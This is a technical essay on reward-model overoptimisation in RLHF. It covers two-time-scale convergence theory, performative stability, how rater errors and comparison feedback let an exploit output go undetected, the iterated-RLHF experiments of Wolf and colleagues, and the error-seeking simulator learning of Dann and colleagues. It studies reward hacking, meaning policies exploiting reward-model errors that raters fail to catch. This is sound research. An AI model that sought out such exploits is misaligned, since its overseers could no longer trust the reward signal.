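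Actor-critic methods are the best-known application in reinforcement learning. A fast critic estimates the values of actions, and a slow actor uses these estimates to update the policy. In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis require Σ(b_n/a_n)^d to be finite for some d > 0. This is stricter than requiring b_n/a_n to tend to zero. For example, critic steps of 1/n and actor steps of 1/(n log n) have a ratio that tends to zero, but they fail the stricter condition. For one version of the critic, Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, which is weaker than convergence to zero.

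A neural-network reward model breaks the assumption of a single equilibrium, because its loss can have many local minima. Borkar shows that the policy then follows an equation that allows several directions at each point. The policy's limit set is internally chain transitive, which does not rule out cycles.

### Refitting in a few rounds

*Finite-Time Decoupled Convergence in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) describes the two recursions as an approximation to a double loop. The inner loop would refit the reward model completely, and the outer loop would then take one policy step. In practice, the reward model is refit much less often. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, fit a reward model, train the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps, and do this four times in total, so the reward model is frozen for nearly all of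 the policy's training.

Refitting the reward model periodically is closer to pairing a fast policy with a slow reward model, which reverses the usual speeds. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) proves that a fast actor with a slow critic also converges when the method stores a separate value for every state. In reward learning, however, a policy that converges before the reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors and keep doing so until the next refit.

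### Stable points and optimal points

Each reward model leads to a policy, and that policy's outputs supply the data for the next reward model. Wolf and colleagues analyse this loop as performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower prediction loss on the data generated by the first model's policy. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on data from its own policy.

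Neither property implies the policy is good. In the three-output example, suppose ratings of the correct answer vary around an average of 1, while every rater gives the weak answer 0. A reward model with the right averages leads the policy to the correct answer. This reward model is stable, but its prediction loss is positive because individual ratings vary. Another reward model scores the weak answer 0 and the other two −1, so its policy always gives the weak answer. This second model predicts every rating of that answer perfectly and is therefore performatively optimal, although its policy's true objective is 0 instead of 1.

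Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges geometrically to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the model causes only a sufficiently small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates the last condition. For example, if the correct answer scores 0.8 and a refit raises the exploit's score from 0.79 to 0.81, the best policy switches from always giving the correct answer to always giving the exploit.

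A KL penalty makes the policy respond more smoothly to a refit reward. At the penalised optimum with β = 0.2, the same refit raises the odds of the exploit against the correct answer by only about 10%. With the example's rewards and the coefficient of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues use, the refit would multiply those odds by e^200.

### Which errors fresh ratings can correct

Let m(y) be the average rating that output y would receive. The reward error then has two parts:

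δ(y) = [r_φ(y) − m(y)] + [m(y) − r_T(y)].

The first part is the reward model's failure to predict the ratings, which fresh data can reduce for outputs that the policy now produces. The second part is the raters' own systematic error. More ratings from the same raters don't reduce this error, because they only give a more precise estimate of m(y).

Suppose the reward model has a separate score for each of the three outputs, and the policy is trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.2. A rater who detects the exploit gives the outputs average ratings of 0, 1 and −1. If the two-time-scale assumptions hold, the scores converge to these ratings. The policy then gives the correct answer 99% of the time and the exploit about one time in a million, so the true objective is 0.99.

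A rater who does not detect the exploit gives ratings of 0, 0.8 and 1, the same as the original proxy. The policy therefore converges to the same penalised optimum as before, with an exploit probability of 6% and a true objective of 0.85. The reward model predicts this rater's ratings perfectly, so checking its accuracy on fresh ratings does not reveal the exploit.

Most raters fall in between, and for them the form of the feedback matters. Suppose a rater detects the exploit with probability q, rating it −1 when they do and 1 when they don't. Its average rating is 1 − 2q, which is below the correct answer's 0.8 when q exceeds 10%. Now suppose the same rater compares the exploit with the correct answer, and prefers the exploit only when they fail to detect it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks the exploit higher when q is below 50%. The threshold is higher because a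 comparison records only which output the rater preferred, so a severe objection counts no more than a slight preference.

A third problem is that a reward model may be unable to represent m(y), however much data it receives. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that the policy gradient can still be exact for m, even if the model scores individual outputs wrongly. The gradient depends on the reward only through its average product with each component of the score function ∇log π_θ. If a linear reward model includes those components among its features and is fitted by least squares to ratings of the current policy's outputs, its remaining error is uncorrelated with every component and so does not affect the gradient. But this requires at least as many features as the policy has independent parameters, and a new fit whenever the policy changes. An ordinary reward model fitted to comparisons has no such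 guarantee.

Fresh data must also include comparisons between the exploit and other outputs, because comparing two copies of the exploit provides no information about its reward. If the policy produces the exploit with probability p, the expected fraction of such mixed pairs is 2p(1 − p). Out of 1,000 pairs, that is about 2 when p is 0.1%, 500 when p is 50%, and 2 when p is 99.9%. A refit can therefore miss an exploit if it comes too early, or provide little information about it if it comes too late.

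Scores that are too low are harder to correct than scores that are too high. Training makes overrated outputs more common, so raters see them. Underrated outputs become rarer, and an excellent answer with a low score may disappear from the data before anyone rates it.

### Experiments on iterated preference training

Wolf and colleagues test repeated refitting in a simulation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the human raters and defines the true reward. The policy has 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models have 70 or 160 million. Each round adds comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and most configurations use eight random seeds.

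After a single round, the true reward dropped below zero once the KL divergence from the initial policy exceeded about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the initial policy, the true reward stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence. This held even when the reward model used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement did not come only from having more data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but drawing a sample of constant size from all rounds was only slightly better than using the newest data, which suggests that pooling helped mostly by providing more data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

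The starting point of each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average true reward did not get above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier parameters did better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to the policy becoming less random.

The three-output example behaves similarly. Suppose a policy gives the exploit 99.9% of the time and the correct answer 0.1%, and a refit then corrects all the scores. Following the exact gradient from there takes a total step length of about 257 to raise the correct answer's probability to 90%. Restarting from the initial policy reduces this to about 8.

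The simulated rater makes no errors by definition, so these results concern only the first part of the reward error, though they do include reward models of limited capacity. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the simulated rater much larger than the proxy to mimic human preferences, which no finite network can fully capture. The 160-million-parameter proxies did consistently better than the smaller ones, so limited capacity probably accounts for some of the remaining overoptimisation. The policy is tiny by current standards, and the experiment cannot show what happens when human raters miss an exploit.

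### Searching for errors deliberately

In each round, the simulator-learning algorithm of Dann and colleagues collects more real data where a critic estimates that the simulator is wrong, and trains the simulator on the new data. It therefore doesn't rely on the policy to expose the simulator's errors.

One of their guarantees concerns the average gap, over T rounds, between a policy's simulated and real value. It is at most

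C √(A + R/T),

where A is the average loss of the best single simulator in hindsight, R is the learner's total excess loss over that simulator, and C is a constant. With a suitable learning algorithm R/T tends to zero, but A remains, however many rounds there are. If no available simulator fits the environment, A reflects that. As they state the bound, A also includes the environment's own randomness, so it can stay positive even for a perfect simulator.

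A second guarantee covers every policy of interest, but assumes that no such policy visits any situation more than κ times as often as it appears in the training data. The bound is proportional to κ, so it is weak when an exploit is rare in the data, as is the earlier regret bound based on average error.

The third treats the process as a game between the simulator and the data distribution, with a penalty for straying from a prior distribution. If both sides learn well enough, their strategies, averaged over all rounds, approach an equilibrium. The strategies themselves can still cycle, although Dann and colleagues argue that this result rules cycling out. For example, a point that circles the origin at constant speed never gets closer to it, even though its average position tends to the origin. The theorem also assumes that the payoff is convex in the simulator's predictions, and with neural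 networks the payoff is generally not convex in the parameters.

In the experiments, policies trained only in the learned simulator came close to the best real performance on all four control tasks. A baseline collected its data with a reward-maximising policy, much as iterated preference training does, and policies trained in its simulators failed on three of the four tasks. The two methods also fitted their simulators differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, capping the weights on hard examples at 3 gave an error of 0.077 in sensitive regions, compared with 0.119 with a cap of 10 and 0.140 for standard training.

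Dann and colleagues extend the idea to language models by analogy, without testing it, with the reward model in place of the simulator and human feedback in place of real data. They suggest that iterated preference training is arguably an attempt to minimise the same worst-case error. But in the loop they outline, the policy maximises the predicted reward rather than the error, so it tends to find overrated outputs and miss underrated ones.
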